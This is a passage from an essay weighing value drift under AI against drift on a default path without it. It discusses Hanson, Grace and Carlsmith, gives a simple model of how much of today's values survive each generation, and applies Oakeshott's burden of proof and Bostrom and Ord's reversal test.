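Shah is right that the policy conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Suppose the long-run future is worth 1,000 units of value if humans keep control, and a pause makes this one percentage point more likely but deprives people now alive of 1 unit. If a future under AI would be worth 990 units, the pause gains 0.1 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit lost. If it would be worth 500, the pause gains 5 units. If both futures were a thousand times as valuable, the pause would gain 100 units even with the 1% difference in the first case. A weak reason can therefore outweigh a strong one when much more depends on it. Barnett can avoid this result by refusing to let the size of the future decide the matter, but then he relies on his concern for people now alive, and a strict total utilitarian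 has no reason to accept that step.

### The default path

The values of a society that refuses genetic engineering or AI will still drift from one generation to the next, just as a lawn changes even if nobody builds a shed on it. The right comparison for a future with either technology is therefore this default path, not the present. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson advises readers who want to appreciate a future with AI to consider one without it.

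How much difference this makes depends on how quickly values drift by default. Let d be the retention per generation. If the losses compound, the fraction left after n generations is dⁿ. A single change with retention c therefore does as much as n generations of drift, where:

n = ln c / ln d

For a change in which half of all influence loses its present values, with 25 years to a generation:

| Retention per generation (d) | Generations of drift that equal the change | Years |
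|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | about 1,700 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | about 340 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | about 160 |

Nobody knows what d is, and it probably differs from one value to another. Parents' love for their children has presumably lasted better than the belief that kings rule by divine right. But even with 99% retention, the default path eventually changes values as much as a shift that most people would find shocking.

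If ordinary drift continues after a sudden change, the change makes less difference than it seems to. Suppose the change halves the share of influence that has its original values, and drift leaves 99% of that share intact each generation. After 69 generations, the share would be about half without the sudden change and a quarter with it, so the change has reduced it by a quarter of all influence rather than half. After 690 generations, the two figures are about 0.1% and 0.05%, and the difference hardly matters.

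A change that also ends drift can even preserve more of the original values than the default path would. Suppose half of all influence moves to AI systems with foreign values, but the systems then keep everyone's values fixed. After 138 generations, or about 3,450 years, the original values would still guide half of all influence, compared with a quarter on the default path. This assumes that people could share power with the systems for that long. The result counts as a success only for someone who wants present values preserved even if people would later see reasons to revise them.

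Forum participants disagreed about whether values would keep drifting once advanced AI exists. One thought drift happens wherever things vary and compete, so aligning AI might only delay the loss of human values. In that case, he argued, alignment could be very important without being astronomically important. Another replied that if a few AI systems had nearly all the computing power and weapons, they could overrule any humans whose values drifted too far. If that is right, values would drift much more on the default path without AI than in a future with aligned AI, and the comparison favours building aligned systems.

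### Why speed still matters

A murderer can't excuse himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually, because he took away the years in between. Similarly, a sudden loss of values matters even if gradual change would eventually have led to the same loss. If the share of influence that has its original values falls by 1% a generation, it takes 69 generations to reach half, and it averages about 72% over that time. After a sudden change with a retention of 0.5, the share is 50% from the start. The difference would matter a great deal if the most important decisions, such as how to settle other star systems, came early.

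Slow change also gives people more time to notice it, argue about it and correct it. Suppose each generation reverses half of its 1% loss. After 69 generations, about 71% of influence would still have its original values, compared with 50% without correction. If half of all influence changed values in a year, people might have no chance to reverse any of it.

Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased a conversation in which Hanson played down this worry. Hanson said that the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, whereas a few hundred years ago it took about 1,000. He thought it could double every year and we would still be adapting. His opponent Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked who "we" were, and Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy. That is little comfort to anyone else, because if AI systems dominated the economy and adapted to each year's changes,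 people might still be arguing about the changes of ten years before.

### Is fear of AI mostly fear of the future?

Hanson thinks that people who fear unaligned AI have mostly failed to consider what would happen without it. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he wrote that "our default future was never going to be aligned." He assumed that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI, and some of them may live alongside us and be more powerful than we are.

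His argument depends heavily on his third assumption. It's hard to see what would speed up the economy fifty times except AI or something like it, such as uploaded minds. If growth continued at its present rate, the default path would still lead to strange values, but much more slowly.

Over decades of giving talks about the future, Hanson observed that most people are vaguely optimistic about it until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and that progress depended partly on their not knowing. Language models have now given people an unusually vivid glimpse of what may be coming, and he worries that they will vote to stop it and then each big change after it, until progress ends. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributed suspicion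 of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

Hanson's critics can accept that people fear change in general and still think AI differs from other changes. One commenter on his post welcomed most new technology but thought that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Hanson had already argued that if human culture went through a thousand years of change in a decade, our descendants might not respect the lives or property of older people either. He asked readers how sure they were that such descendants would be much less likely than AI to kill the generations before them. It's a fair question, but a small risk from human descendants wouldn't make a larger risk from AI acceptable.

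#### Hanson and Grace

Hanson discussed the same idea with Katja Grace, who had compared human values to a face. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks is good. Hanson asked whether she expected AI to change values in a new way or only faster. She answered that instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else, have changed a lot, but core values such as experiencing happiness have not. Hanson thought the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

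Hanson asked Grace for an example of a change that would worry her, and she suggested AI systems that want only profit. Hanson pointed out that people want profit too. Grace thought they really want other people to like them, and Hanson replied that hardly anyone knows which of their goals are fundamental. A man may not be able to tell whether he wants money so that people will like him or wants people to like him because it helps him make money. Grace agreed, but said she still wouldn't like a world in which the only thing that happens is a number in a ledger getting bigger.

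This is a good reply. People need only a rough idea of their own values to recognise that some outcomes have almost none of what they care about, just as someone who can't say what makes a meal good can still tell that a bowl of gravel is not a meal.

Hanson pressed the point with a series of increasingly abstract values. Someone might not mind if a particular song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as people still liked music, or even if music disappeared as long as people enjoyed something equally complex and difficult. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you should preserve whatever you do value. That leaves open where to stop, but it doesn't follow from Hanson's puzzle that losing everything on the list is acceptable.

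Grace then suggested delaying the change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He also thought it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before making any. He worried most that humanity would become a "quiet" civilisation, which controls its descendants so tightly that it slowly decays without ever leaving the solar system. He preferred that humanity spread through the galaxies, even though our descendants would then be very weird by our standards.

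A LessWrong participant who took Hanson's worry seriously still thought he gave up on delay too soon. The participant hoped that people might eventually learn to judge in detail which directions of drift are desirable, and thought this was worth more than the next ten years out of a billion. Hanson fears a permanent halt, which would stifle the future, but that is an argument only against pauses that nobody can end.

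#### Two replies to Hanson

One reply is that our descendants' values would correlate better with ours than the values of AI systems would. Hanson reported that most people who responded to him believed this but could hardly explain why. Shah's argument from shared background provides a reason, and it implies that two changes can leave the same share of influence with present values but differ in how much is lost. Suppose half of all influence stops serving present values, either through 1,700 years of human drift or through a sudden transfer to AI. If the new human values correlate with ours at 0.6, we can expect to keep 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, of the best possible score. If the AI systems' values correlate at 0.1, we can expect only 55%. These correlations are invented, and Hanson would dispute them because he expects AI systems to inherit many of our values. Drift could also lower the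 human figure over time because people's circumstances would change so much.

Carlsmith gave a different reply. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that engineers will train AI systems to fit into the human economy to the claim that the systems will have similar values, and too readily assumes that laws will protect people after AI systems have most of the hard power. But Carlsmith was willing to suppose that Hanson is right about human drift, and that without AI our descendants would create a world we would find worthless even after reflection. If so, anyone who wants the future to have value should worry about both human drift and the changes AI brings, and seek more control over both.

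Hanson might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not control our values. Carlsmith replied that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If the future somehow filled with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make us more like them. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

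However, Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values. If he is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after hearing our arguments, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith suspected that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. Mowshowitz similarly thought that an average Greek would get over the shock and endorse most of our attitudes. Hanson says the Greeks would have disliked, among other things, our neglect of their gods and family lines, our talking back to authority, and our caring more about romance than about family duty. It is hard to say whether argument could reconcile a pious Athenian to all of that.

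Carlsmith thought people could seek more control over future values without fixing today's opinions in place, and that they should leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. He also distinguished seeking this control from brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert the boulder towards a button that will create Bill, who follows strict moral rules. You haven't changed Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith was still uncomfortable about choosing the values of future people, and he credited Hanson with noticing a real problem. His discomfort seems justified, given how much harm such control could do, but it is a reason to be careful about how people seek control, not a reason to accept a future that everyone involved expects to be worthless.

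### Who has to make the case?

When nobody can predict the results of a change, people often try to settle the matter by assigning the burden of proof. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott placed it on the innovator because "innovation entails certain loss and possible gain", a line from his essay "On Being Conservative" that Pollack quotes in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d*. Oakeshott added that a change is always greater than intended, and that different people get the gains and the losses.

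Oakeshott's rule, that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a change, is sensible for a village thinking of replacing a bridge that works. It is less helpful when values will drift anyway, because refusing an innovation doesn't keep them where they are, and something is lost either way. No society has ever stopped drift altogether, so proposing to do so would itself be an innovation, and the rule would put the burden on the person who wants to conserve the most.

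*The Reversal Test*, by Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord (2006), sometimes places the burden of proof on people who oppose a change. The paper is about status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. It cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable power than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable power chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable power, about 58% chose to keep their service, and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable service the first group had.

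To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test*. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, such as average human intelligence, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. Most points on a scale are not like that, so it would be a strange coincidence if we happened to be at one. They should therefore explain why we are, and if they can't, we should suspect bias.

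The test also applies to drift itself. Someone who opposes faster change in values should say whether slower change would be better. Shah could easily answer yes, because ordinary generational drift already worries him a little and he would presumably welcome less of it. Someone who wants values to change exactly as fast as they do now would have a harder time, because they would need to explain why the current rate is best.

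#### The double version

In Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test*, poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and nearly everyone would agree that they should. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. If it seems absurd to add more poison to keep intelligence where it is, then higher intelligence is better, and there is a strong case for the therapy even without the poison.

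Similar reasoning applies to some values. Suppose hostile propaganda makes children less generous, and schools add lessons that restore their generosity. If nobody would want to cancel the lessons when the propaganda stops, the lessons were probably worth having from the start. But we have to judge now, with our present values, whether we would want to cancel them, because by the time the propaganda stops, the lessons will have shaped the people making that decision.

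#### Shah reverses Barnett's arguments

Shah borrowed the name for a slightly different test, in which he reversed Barnett's arguments, rather than a proposed change, to see whether the opposite argument was equally convincing. Barnett had suggested that AI systems might care more about reproduction than people do, which would suit a utilitarian who wants a large population. Shah replied that they might care less, since a large majority of people have at least one child, and he found this version more compelling. His reply about anti-utilitarian intuitions had the same form.

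This test is a useful check on arguments about minds nobody has encountered, because it is easy to think of a story that supports either conclusion. Barnett objected that the arguments and their reversals are not symmetric, and he could be right. For example, AI systems that want to copy themselves might come to outnumber those that don't. That is a reason to expect AI systems to want copies, and there is no equally good reason to expect the opposite. The test at least shows that Barnett needed to give a reason of this kind.

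#### When the status quo deserves its place

Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can sometimes meet the challenge. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. This need not be irrational, because the students may have grown attached to what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't think attachment excuses a mistaken ethical judgement, but they count people's feelings about a change among its consequences. If Cohen was right that existing things have extra value, attachment may sometimes justify more. For example, a man who wouldn't exchange his wife for a slightly kinder woman isn't showing a bias.

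Transition costs can also be a good reason to keep things as they are. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord gave the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would require altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. But they warned that people tend to exaggerate such costs, which are paid once, while the benefits may last forever. When a change happens too quickly for people to adapt, the burden falls mainly on those who live through it.

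The test is also weaker for very large changes. It would be odd if the best level of intelligence were very close to the present one, but much less odd if it were somewhere between today's average and a level a thousand times as high. So someone can oppose replacing most human values at once and still welcome small changes in either direction. Clarke (2016) argued more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

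The reversal test is harder to apply to values than to intelligence. It would be a coincidence if human intelligence were already at the best possible level, but people's values naturally score well when judged by those same values. A woman who cares equally about her two sons has the same reason to avoid coming to favour either one. She appears to fail the reversal test, yet she can easily explain why both changes would be bad. The test has more force when people are dissatisfied with their own values. A man who wishes he cared more about strangers can't use his present indifference as the standard, because he already thinks it is too great.
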